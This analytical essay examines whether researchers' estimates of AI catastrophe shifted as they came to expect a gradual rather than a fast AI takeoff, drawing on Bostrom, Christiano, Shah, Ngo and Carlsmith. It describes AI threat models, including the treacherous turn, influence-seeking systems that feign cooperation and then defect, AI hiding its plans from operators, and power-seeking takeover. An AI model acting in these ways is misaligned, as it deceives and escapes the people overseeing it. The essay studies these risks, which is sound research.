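# How individual researchers' estimates of AI catastrophe moved as their views on takeoff speed changed, 2014 to 2026

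## What the estimates measure, and how a change of takeoff view should move them

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have published a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Several of them have also published a view on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The fullest records come from Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend); the philosopher Joe Carlsmith; Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind; and the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded.

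Takeoff speed and the risk of AI catastrophe have been discussed together since at least 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea of a sudden takeoff to a wide readership. Much of the field later came to expect a more gradual one. If the prospect of a sudden takeoff was what made AI look so dangerous, researchers who stopped expecting one should have lowered their estimates of catastrophe. If they didn't, either they never thought the danger depended much on speed or something else offset the reduction.

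### Takeoff speed and timelines

In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure takeoff speed by the time between the first AI of near-human level and an AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They also allow a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades.

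According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, Bostrom called a takeoff "slow" if it took decades or centuries, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "fast" if it took minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would therefore call a three-year takeoff slow, while Bostrom would call the same events moderate. AI Impacts also gives Christiano's definition, which is based on economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest growth in world output in history.

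A takeoff is commonly called fast if it takes hours to months, which leaves the world little time to react. It is called gradual if it takes years, with weaker but already transformative systems coming first. Authors who write "slow" or "continuous" mostly mean gradual, although "continuous" strictly means without jumps, and progress without jumps can still be very fast. The mechanism people most often cite for a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

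A person's timeline is the date by which they expect a given level of AI, and it is separate from their view of takeoff speed. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2030 and a ten-year takeoff after it, or human-level AI in 2070 and a takeoff of one week. Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a statement of strategy by OpenAI's chief executive, treats the two as the axes of a two-by-two matrix. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least human ability across a wide range of tasks.) Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations. Part of his reasoning was that if AGI comes soon, less spare computing power will have built up for a new method to exploit all at once, so a slow takeoff is more likely. If a person links the two in this way, one piece of news can change both their timeline and their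 takeoff view, and a later change in their catastrophe estimate could come from either.

### Why speed seemed to matter

The simplest reason is that a slow takeoff gives people more time to notice that something is going wrong. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe early safety research as nearsighted, because nobody yet knows what form advanced AI will take. During a slow takeoff, researchers would see the systems they had to make safe and could tailor their work to them, which might make that work several times more valuable. More people would also become concerned as the danger came to look imminent, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds.

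Buck Shlegeris (2022) wrote in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* that in a fast takeoff the risk never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing, so the people already worried about it will do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, he expected many alignment problems to appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies to work on them for ordinary commercial reasons.

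Takeoff speed also affects how many powerful systems there will be. If one project goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, its competitors have no time to catch up, and the outcome depends heavily on whether that project's system behaves well. If the same change takes several years, developers would license copies of their systems and rivals would release their own. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a world of many systems would probably keep something closer to the existing balance of power for a while, and that it would be less exposed to a failure in any single system, but they don't claim that it is better overall.

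Takeoff speed also affects how much developers can learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* supports releasing weaker systems first and learning from them, partly to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. A gradual takeoff would produce those weaker systems in any case. In a sudden takeoff, the first system able to do irreparable harm may also be the first of its kind that anyone has tested.

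None of this proves that gradual takeoffs are safe, and the reasons they might be more dangerous are less well known than they should be. The forum essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* lists several. If AI grows more capable for years without disaster, people may start to dismiss those who worry about it as alarmists. A society that has come to depend on AI will be reluctant to halt it. People may also stop checking the systems' work, as they have with calculators, and so miss rare, subtle errors. And with more projects running for longer, there are more chances for one to go wrong.

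The essay's author adds that a series of small steps, each carrying a small risk, is not necessarily safer than one leap over the same distance. For example, ten independent steps with a 3% risk each carry a combined risk of about 26%. The case for small steps therefore depends on engineers learning enough at each one to reduce the risk of the next. The author thinks on balance that they would, and judges slow takeoff safer overall, but only if the world's institutions are competent or lucky enough to use the extra time.

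That claim is weaker than the one many people seem to have held. It supports the view that a fast takeoff is more dangerous than a gradual one, but doesn't establish how much more dangerous. The size of that difference determines how far an estimate should move.

### What "p(doom)" can mean

A catastrophe estimate, nicknamed p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a disaster. The nickname began as shorthand among readers of the forum LessWrong and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. The term does not specify what the disaster is, when it has to happen, or what else the speaker assumes.

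Estimates of AI catastrophe can refer to at least three events. One is human extinction. Another is AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values end up in control of the world, whether or not people die. The broadest is existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* called this ambiguity his biggest problem with the term "p(doom)", because he thought the numbers for the different events were quite far apart. Someone who gives 10% for extinction one year and 25% for existential catastrophe two years later may not have changed their mind.

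Some definitions of catastrophe include takeoff speed. In the forum discussion *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, one contributor gave a single-digit percentage chance that AI systems would suddenly take over and then quickly kill everyone, and a higher figure for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. The word "suddenly" excludes most of the ways a gradual takeoff could lead to catastrophe. The contributor's narrow estimate would therefore fall almost by definition if they came to think fast takeoff less likely, while the broad one might not change.

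The period an estimate covers matters just as much. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists possible readings of the term, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance that we die shortly after AGI is built, and the chance that we die shortly after superintelligence is built. The last two are conditional estimates, which assume that the system is built. Suppose someone thinks that AGI would lead to catastrophe with probability 0.2, and that the probability of AGI arriving early enough to cause a catastrophe by 2050 is 0.5. Their probability of an AGI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is then 0.1. If their timeline shortens and the 0.5 becomes 0.9, that probability rises to 0.18, even though neither their takeoff view nor their opinion of how dangerous AGI is has changed.

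Finally, estimates differ in whether they assume that people will try to prevent the disaster. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion considered fixing this assumption by defining the estimate as the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. One objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so a person's answer could be much higher than the risk they actually expect. Headlines rarely make clear whether an estimate allows for countermeasures.

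*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky complains that people with the same number may hold wildly different views. He asks instead for "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom given a particular course of action. Others in the discussion would drop numbers entirely, because listeners fix on the figure and forget the model behind it. The reply was that refusing to give a bottom line would be odd for people who work on preventing takeover, and that the most useful numbers give the chance of a bad outcome conditional on certain facts about the technology and a certain response to it. This reply is persuasive for following a person over time, since a conditional number shows which part of their view has changed.

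Some of the disagreements remain even when people estimate the same event. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) asked 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160 to 1.

### The arithmetic of a changed view

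Let D be the catastrophe, with its event, period and assumptions fixed. Let F be a fast takeoff and G a gradual one, and suppose that one or the other happens, so that P(G) = 1 − P(F). Then the overall estimate is an average of two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each kind of takeoff is:

p(D) = P(F) p(D|F) + P(G) p(D|G)

Now let the person change their mind about takeoff speed and about nothing else, so that p(D|F) and p(D|G) stay where they were. Writing 1 − P(F) for P(G) and subtracting the old total from the new one gives

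change in p(D) = change in P(F) × [p(D|F) − p(D|G)]

The term in brackets is the gap between the danger the person sees in a fast takeoff and the danger they see in a gradual one. The larger the gap, the more a change of takeoff view should move the estimate. The gap can also be negative, if the person finds the worries about complacency and dependence more persuasive than the hope of learning by experience. That person should become more pessimistic as a gradual takeoff starts to look more likely.

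Take three invented people who each lower their probability of a fast takeoff from 0.7 to 0.3.

| | p(D\|F) | p(D\|G) | p(D) when P(F) = 0.7 | p(D) when P(F) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed matters a lot | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Speed matters little | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.485 | 0.465 |
| Speed matters, but gradual takeoff comes to look worse | 0.6 | 0.2, rising to 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

In the top row, the gap is 0.4, so lowering P(F) by 0.4 cuts the total by 0.16, a third of its starting value. In the middle row, the gap is only 0.05, and the same change cuts the total by 0.02. The bottom row starts with the same values as the top one, but this person came to think a gradual takeoff twice as dangerous while also coming to think a fast one less likely. The fall in P(F) still takes 0.16 off the total, but the higher p(D|G), which now has a weight of 0.7, adds back 0.14.

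The last two people made the same large change in their takeoff view, and both lowered their estimate by two percentage points. Speed matters little to one of them, while the other held two strong opinions whose effects on the estimate nearly cancelled. A nearly unchanged estimate is compatible with either explanation, so an outside observer could hardly tell the two people apart.

A single fact about the technology can affect several terms at once, so changes that cancel out need not be a coincidence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example, though they use it for a different purpose. An AI built in imitation of the brain would be hard to understand and control, which makes it more dangerous at any given takeoff speed. Being hard to understand might also stop it from improving itself quickly, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who became convinced that AGI would be of this kind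 should lower P(F) and raise both conditional estimates. Their total could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the sizes of these changes.

Very high and very low estimates have less room to move. Suppose a person gives 0.95 for catastrophe and 0.7 for a fast takeoff. Even if they think a fast takeoff makes catastrophe certain, their p(D|G) must be at least 0.83 for the total to reach 0.95. The gap between their p(D|F) and p(D|G) is then at most 0.17, and cutting P(F) to 0.3 can lower the total only to about 0.88. For a person who gives 0.05 for catastrophe and 0.7 for a fast takeoff, the same cut can lower the total by at most about three percentage points, but that is more than half of their estimate. It is therefore useful to compare the old and new figures by ratio as well as by difference.

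People on the gradual side have not generally ruled out a fast takeoff either. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, whom it presents as the leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Under the invented conditional probabilities of catastrophe, 0.6 for a fast takeoff and 0.2 for a gradual one, someone with that view would put the total risk at about 0.33. The fast branch would contribute 0.2 of that, so most of a gradualist's estimate could, in principle, still come from fast takeoffs.

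A weakness of the formula is that it sorts every takeoff into one of two categories. Someone who used to expect a takeoff lasting fifteen years and now expects one lasting two has not changed P(F), since both are gradual, but may well have raised p(D|G). Another common way to break down an estimate is premise decomposition, which splits the path to catastrophe into steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.16. Takeoff speed need not be one of the steps, and may only affect how likely some of them are. If a change of takeoff view lowers the middle step from 0.5 to 0.4, the product falls to 0.128.

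### Three patterns, and the records that separate them

When someone's takeoff view changes, their estimate can follow it, meaning that the figure for the same event moves in the direction their own gap implies and they give takeoff speed as the reason. The estimate can also move for other reasons, such as a shorter timeline, new evidence about alignment, or a change in how governments and companies behave, or it can stay the same. An estimate that follows shows fairly clearly that the underlying argument depended partly on takeoff speed. An estimate that stays the same is harder to interpret, for the reason the last two invented people illustrate.

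Telling the patterns apart requires a person's dated takeoff view and catastrophe estimate from about the same time, and another such pair from later. The two catastrophe estimates must cover the same event and period and rest on the same assumptions. Even then, the pairs give only P(F) and p(D) at two dates, which leaves two equations for four unknown conditional estimates. Published conditional estimates would supply the missing values, but few people have published any. Without them, the best evidence is the person's own account of why the number changed or didn't. Such accounts can be wrong, but they at least rule out some of the possibilities.

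Small changes in an estimate mean little. Christiano has said that his own numbers vary from day to day, and a fall from 0.485 to 0.465 would be indistinguishable from that variation. An unchanged estimate is informative only if the takeoff view changed enough, and the gap was wide enough, that we would have expected the estimate to move.

Statements about takeoff can also mislead, because they often come without a probability. "I now expect a slow takeoff" might mean that P(F) went from 0.9 to 0.4 or from 0.55 to 0.45, and with Bostrom's definitions it might mean something different again. What people choose to work on doesn't reliably show their takeoff views either. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended aiming early safety research at fast takeoffs, even while hoping for slow ones, because far fewer people would have time to help if a fast one came. A researcher who followed that advice could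 spend years on fast takeoff while thinking it unlikely. Where a person published a takeoff view but no catastrophe estimate, or the reverse, inferring the missing half from their tone or their colleagues' views would assume the connection in dispute.

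## 2014 to 2020: from assuming a fast takeoff to arguing for a gradual one

### The case for a fast takeoff

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson, an economist who expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, thought progress would be more gradual. Yudkowsky (2013) restated his side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long technical report for MIRI.

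The report starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each machine builds a smarter one. Whether this happens depends on how much each improvement helps with finding the next. Suppose a first improvement of one unit lets the machine find another k units, which let it find k² more, and so on. If k is 0.5, the total improvement levels off at 2 units. If k is 0.9, it levels off at 10. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the machine keeps improving until it meets some other constraint, such as a shortage of hardware.

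Nobody can measure k for a machine that doesn't exist, so Yudkowsky relies on indirect evidence from the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law (the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and the strength of chess computers over time. Brains take a lot of energy to grow and run, so natural selection favours a larger one only if its benefits outweigh that burden. In a post introducing the report, Yudkowsky interprets the growth of hominid brains as evidence that extra brain tissue was bringing increasing returns, presumably because the wiring was improving too. If that's right, a better design can make additional computing power much more useful, and a machine that could both redesign itself and acquire more hardware would benefit from the combination.

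One lineage of apes is limited evidence for a fast takeoff, and chess computers took decades to go from weak amateur play to beating the world champion. Yudkowsky treated the question as unsettled and proposed that each side write down its curves for the return on investment in intelligence, so that everyone could see which ones were inconsistent with the historical record.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the dynamics in one equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence I increases is equal to the optimisation power O (roughly, the skilled effort going into improving it) divided by its recalcitrance R, meaning how hard it is to improve:

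dI/dt = O / R

At first, human engineers supply nearly all of the effort to improve the system. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the system's intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence and the difficulty of further improvement (which Bostrom calls recalcitrance) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls instead, growth is faster than exponential. The takeoff stays slow if recalcitrance rises steeply enough to cancel out the growing effort.

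Bostrom's argument from a fast takeoff to a catastrophe has several more steps. If rivals have no time to catch up with the leading project, its system may gain enough power to dominate the world, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable system needn't have goals that people would approve of. Whatever its goals, it will usually achieve them better if it stays switched on and acquires resources. Its best strategy may be to cooperate and appear safe while it is weak, and to act against people only once they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this switch a treacherous turn.

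Speed matters most to the first of these steps. The arguments about goals and deception would also apply to a system that took ten years to develop. A reader who accepted the whole case in 2014 and later gave up on fast takeoff would have lost the explanation of how one system comes to dominate the world, but kept most of the explanation of why powerful AI might try to.

### Early probabilities

Yudkowsky's report and Bostrom's book are the two main statements of the fast-takeoff case, but neither gives its author's overall probability of catastrophe. Bostrom titled one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" and answered with arguments rather than a probability. Later estimates therefore cannot be compared with a figure from either work.

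Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) informally polled participants at a conference in Oxford, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. But a group's median can't show how any one person's estimate moved. In 2017, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, put the risk of a "serious catastrophe" caused by machine intelligence within the next 100 years at 1% to 10%. In September of that year, Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university institutes would give a probability of more than 10% to a "permanent and drastic reduction" in the value of humanity's future because the research community failed to solve one or more technical safety problems.

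These ranges don't establish that the specialists were more worried than the careers advisers, even though one ends at 10% and the other begins there, because they describe different events. Bensinger's event has no deadline, while the 80,000 Hours range covers a century. The 80,000 Hours event is broader in another respect, since a serious catastrophe need not be permanent, and that should make it more probable. Bensinger was also guessing at his colleagues' answers, and "more than 10%" would be correct whether they would have said 11% or 90%. Neither source split its figure by takeoff speed.

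Published estimates were still scarce two years later. In the LessWrong discussion of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a 2019 article about an interview with a safety researcher, one commenter objected to the article's description of a 10% risk as unusually low for the field. The commenter knew of few public estimates from safety researchers and worried that people would raise their own to match a consensus that nobody had measured. The commenter added that a 10% chance of catastrophe is plenty to motivate someone to work on the problem.

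### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds"

In February 2018 Christiano published "Takeoff speeds", an essay that revived Hanson's side of the 2008 debate with new arguments. He disputed that an intelligence explosion would begin suddenly, in a world that AI had barely changed, though he did not question that one was likely.

His test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. He expected the same pattern at other growth rates, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. He thought AI that made the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year would come before AI that made it grow by 100% a year, probably by a matter of years, so the world would already be in upheaval when the most powerful systems arrived. A slow takeoff in this sense brings large effects earlier than a fast one does, because AI transforms the economy before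 it becomes superintelligent.

Economic history made this picture seem natural to him. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long world output took to double, using estimates that the economist Brad DeLong assembled. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took about 1,000 years. The next took about 600, later ones took 200, 100 and 40, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. Someone who expects that acceleration to continue will expect four-year doublings eventually, and one-year doublings after them. The recent data fit less well, since the doubling after 1975 took 20 years and the current one is taking longer. The early figures are also rough reconstructions, so the series makes a gradual acceleration plausible but is far from proving it.

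Christiano's main argument, which doesn't depend on the series, is that a slightly worse version of most things is easier to build than the best one. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build it first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would itself transform the world, so the transformation should start before the incredibly intelligent one exists. He thought nuclear weapons were probably the best historical counterexample, but that they had special causes. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

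Christiano spent most of the essay replying to arguments for a jump. The one he took most seriously compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only a few times larger and the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans run the planet. According to this argument, a small improvement to an AI might have a similarly large effect. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be selecting for it all along. An AI with roughly a chimpanzee's general ability, if trained to be useful, might already do a good share of what a human-level AI could. He conceded that the chimpanzee case was still some evidence for a fast takeoff.

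He saw no special reason to expect that AI was missing one crucial insight, and said such discoveries have been rare in the history of technology. Others had argued that a system becomes enormously more capable once it crosses a threshold of generality. He thought that if generality was worth that much, developers would cross any such threshold early, with systems that were general but slow or expensive.

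Christiano answered the argument from self-improvement the same way he answered the main one. He argued that before any AI is excellent at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it and already speeding up research. Some people expected a jump because companies would put powerful AI to use much faster than they adopt present-day software. Christiano replied that there should be systems in between that take an intermediate time to deploy. He also did not expect a sudden leap when AI replaces the last human in a process, because by then humans would be contributing only modestly to its output.

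The weakness in these replies is that a smooth increase in ability need not produce a smooth increase in effect. An AI that can hide its plans from its operators 95% of the time is slightly less capable than one that always can, but only the second can safely act on those plans. World output could also be a poor measure of what matters most. If regulation keeps AI out of much of the economy while AI speeds up AI research inside laboratories, the four-year doubling might never happen, even if weaker systems had existed for years. Yudkowsky raised similar objections when the two men debated the question in 2021.

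Christiano put P(F), the probability of a fast takeoff by his own doubling test, at around 30%. His impression was that other people in the safety community were at 70% or even 90%, and this is one of the few quantitative descriptions of the field's takeoff views from this period. Readers in that range who adopted his estimate would have lowered P(F) by 40 to 60 percentage points. The essay contains no estimate of catastrophe, so it doesn't show how much safer Christiano thought a slow takeoff would be.

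### Catastrophe without a jump

He gave part of an answer in March 2019, in "What failure looks like". He thought an AI catastrophe would probably not match what he saw as the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He described two alternatives.

The first story begins with the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to reduce crime, and easier to make people say they are satisfied than to help them live good lives. While AI is weak, the difference is tolerable, because people notice when a measure no longer reflects what they care about and correct it. As AI takes over more of the work of companies and governments, it becomes better at improving the measures than people are at noticing the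 difference. Profits rise and official statistics look good while the reality behind them gets worse. People try to fix this with new measures and regulations, but these become targets too. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with systems so good at producing the appearance of success, and people lose their influence over society's direction, even if no system rebels.

The second story concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training searches a huge number of possible programs and keeps those that perform well. A program that sought influence for its own sake would also perform well, because good performance leads people to use and trust a system. Developers who looked only at behaviour could not easily distinguish it from a program that was trying to do the job. If such programs are common, a growing share of the economy comes to run on systems that behave well only because doing so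 gains them influence. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts things, and some systems stop cooperating because cooperation no longer serves their goals. Their failures add to the disruption, which gives other systems reason to stop cooperating too. Enough systems can fail at once that people are unable to regain control.

The second story keeps Bostrom's treacherous turn but involves many systems spread across an economy instead of a single one. AI could improve steadily for decades and still cause a sudden breakdown if nobody learned to detect influence-seeking in the meantime.

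Christiano gave reasons to think that p(D|G), the probability of catastrophe given a gradual takeoff, is well above zero. He wrote that both problems are worse when progress is fast, and that a fast takeoff can be a key risk factor, but that he was scared "even if we have several years". So he thought p(D|F) was higher than p(D|G). He didn't give a probability for either story, so we can't tell whether he thought the difference was large.

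### The interviews of 2019

In August 2019 AI Impacts interviewed several people who were relatively hopeful about AI. One of them, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave the most useful pair of numbers from the period.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah guessed a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even with no further effort from those already concerned about the long-term future. He had first said 80 to 90%, and he worried that 90% was overconfident. The figure was his own impression, before adjusting for other researchers' opinions. His most important reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, so systems would fail in ways short of extinction first, and researchers would fix the underlying problem.

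He had other reasons, which he called sketchier. He expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they grew more powerful, because they would use broadly the same concepts as people. He also doubted that a future AI would consist of a fixed objective plus an engine for pursuing it, as many of the classic arguments assume. A system trained by present methods seemed to him more like a person, with a jumble of drives that others can sometimes change. He said this mostly lowered his confidence in the arguments for danger and wasn't much of an argument for safety.

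The interviewers asked Shah how much his optimism depended on each reason. He said that gradual takeoff was the biggest reason and "definitely a crux", meaning that changing his mind about it would change his conclusion. For the scenario they had been discussing, in which the best AI goes from below human level to vastly more intelligent than any human within a week, he gave "70% of doom or something, maybe more". He trusted this number even less than his others because he had no clear picture of such a world.

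If Shah's total was 10% and a jump would bring a 70% risk, he cannot have given a jump more than about a 14% chance, even if every other future were perfectly safe. Since the total is a weighted average of the risks with and without a jump, his risk without one must have been below 10%, and the gap between the two was at least 60 percentage points. If he gave a jump a 5% chance, for example, the risk without one would be about 7%. Raising the chance of a jump to 50% would then raise his total from 10% to about 38%. An estimate built this way should closely track changes in the forecaster's view of takeoff.

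The 70% applies to an extreme jump, not to every takeoff that takes less than a year, though Shah said he would also be "pretty worried" if AI stayed at twice human level for a few months and someone then suddenly deployed a system thousands of times more capable. More importantly, the 90% concerns extinction by AI systems that work against people. It leaves out the gradual loss of control in Christiano's first story, which Shah said still seemed entirely possible. Including it would raise the estimated risk, mostly for gradual takeoffs, and so narrow the gap.

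Shah's case also depends on what people do with the extra time. His interviewers suggested that developers might patch the visible symptom of a failure and re-release the system. He disagreed, pointing to the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems were treating groups of people unequally. He also did not expect competition to overwhelm caution, because extinction would be as bad for the winner of a race as for the loser. And he would be very surprised if AI systems deceived people on a scale that could cause extinction without anyone having caught one attempting it earlier. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019), an account of the interview, also attributes his optimism to both the belief that development would be gradual and the belief that researchers would correct the problems that arose. Someone who expected gradual development but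 doubted that researchers would correct the problems would have much less reason to find a gradual takeoff reassuring.

In an interview a week later, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano summarised his view as "AI alignment per se is like 10% doominess". This was close to Shah's number, but Christiano's reasons were different. He thought that, before looking at the details, one should consider any given problem unlikely to reduce the value of the future by as much as 10%. He also saw several "saving throws", points at which the outcome could still turn out well after something had gone wrong. Alignment might turn out not to be a problem, a modest effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. MIRI's researchers were much more pessimistic, but Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reported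 that Christiano thought there was not yet good evidence for a confidently pessimistic position. Even if most people weren't worried in 2019, they might become worried as human-level AI came closer.

None of these reasons is mainly about takeoff speed, although some of the saving throws would probably work better with more time. Christiano's published numbers also limit how much takeoff speed could have affected his estimate. If he still gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance, as he had the year before, and his total risk was about 10%, then his p(D|F) was at most about 33%. It was that high only if he thought gradual takeoffs carried no risk, which "What failure looks like" rules out. If he put the risk from a gradual takeoff at 5%, for example, his figure for a fast one would be about 22%, and the gap would be 17 points, compared with at least 60 for Shah.

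The comparison is rough. Christiano's 30% refers to economic doublings, and growth can fail his test without anything like Shah's one-week jump. Someone who reserves "fast" for the most abrupt takeoffs will naturally think fast takeoffs more dangerous. "Doominess" is also a looser word than extinction. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that two optimists who both expected a gradual takeoff and both put the risk near 10% disagreed about how strongly the first opinion supported the second.

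### Ngo's 2020 report

Ngo published "AGI safety from first principles" in September 2020. He aimed to restate the case for concern without relying on the parts of Bostrom's argument that had become less convincing. He called his version the second species argument, by analogy with the way humans came to control the fate of other apes. It has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; their goals will be misaligned with what people want; and as a result they will gain control of humanity's future.

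Takeoff speed is not part of any of the premises, but Ngo discussed it under the last one as one of several factors that affect whether people would keep control. The others were how well people understand the systems, how cautiously they deploy them, and how well governments and companies coordinate. He found some evidence for a short takeoff in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which took a long time to develop but then went quickly from strong amateur to superhuman play. In the longer run, he thought takeoff speed would depend on what happens once AIs do most AI research. If a given increase in an AI's intelligence lets it build a successor that improves by more than that amount, progress will eventually speed up dramatically. This is the same condition as k being greater than 1, and Ngo found Yudkowsky's arguments for it plausible in the long term.

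He gave no probability of catastrophe, but he ranked the premises by confidence. He was most confident in the first, then the fourth, the third and the second, with each assuming the ones before it in the argument. The same ranking can produce very different overall probabilities. In that order, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 multiply to about 30%, while 0.99, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 multiply to about 6%. Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities of this kind to his own premises the following year.

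Two months later, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo examined Christiano's reply about chimpanzees and found it weaker than its supporters believed. The reply assumes that developers can train directly for the abilities that turn out to matter, but an ability that emerges as a side effect of training for something else could still arrive suddenly. Writing the piece moved Ngo only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. He also thought that settling the whole dispute would change AI safety work relatively little, because even Christiano's "slow" takeoff was much faster than mainstream opinion expected.

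By the end of 2020, Ngo had published that his view on takeoff speed had shifted slightly, against the general trend. He had also given a reason to doubt that such shifts mattered much for research, but he had not published an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe was.

### The missing earlier estimates

None of the researchers discussed here published a catastrophe estimate while expecting a fast takeoff and another after coming to expect a gradual one.

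Christiano's figures begin too late, but Open Philanthropy, a funder that was investigating AI risk, recorded his earlier views in *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015). He said that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared but might also help with other threats to humanity's survival, and that he was highly uncertain about the overall effect. The notes include no probability of catastrophe or opinion on takeoff. Shah expected a gradual takeoff when he gave his estimate conditional on a fast one, and he did not say he had changed his view. As far as he could tell in 2019, MIRI still believed in a fast takeoff.

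Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came closer to a documented change of mind. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a post introducing his long interview with 80,000 Hours, he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still regarded AI safety and AI governance as high-priority areas. A person might rank the field highly at a risk of 2% or of 20%, so his change of mind doesn't show whether, or by how much, his estimate changed.

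Without such pairs, nobody can say whether the move to gradual takeoff reduced the field's estimates of catastrophe in these years. Suppose Christiano's essay led a researcher to lower their probability of fast takeoff from 90% to 30%, and nothing else in their view changed. Their estimate of catastrophe should have fallen by at least 36 percentage points if their gap was as large as Shah's, or by about 10 if it was the illustrative 17 points for Christiano. If "What failure looks like" had also convinced them that gradual takeoffs were more dangerous than they had thought, their estimate could have fallen by less, or not at all.

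It isn't clear how many people made that move. The field grew quickly between 2014 and 2020, and newcomers who had always expected gradual progress would have shifted the balance of opinion even if no early believer in a fast takeoff changed their view or their estimate. A survey that put the same questions to the same people in 2014 and 2020 could have shown whether individuals changed their minds. The figures from 2017 can't, because they cover different groups and events and don't include views on takeoff.

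## 2021 to 2022: Carlsmith's six premises and his rise from 5% to above 10%

A year after Ngo ranked his premises without giving them numbers, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assigned a probability to every step of a similar argument. Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated a probability of about 5% that by 2070 AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

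The event is narrower than AI catastrophe in general because it excludes people misusing AI that does what they ask and AI that causes disaster without seeking power. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to find out whether he was right.

### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They plan by using a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. They are strategically aware because that model can predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if they gained more computing power or if humans tried to switch them off. AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only a Go board, so it has no strategic awareness.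 An APS system that excelled only at hacking could still be dangerous.

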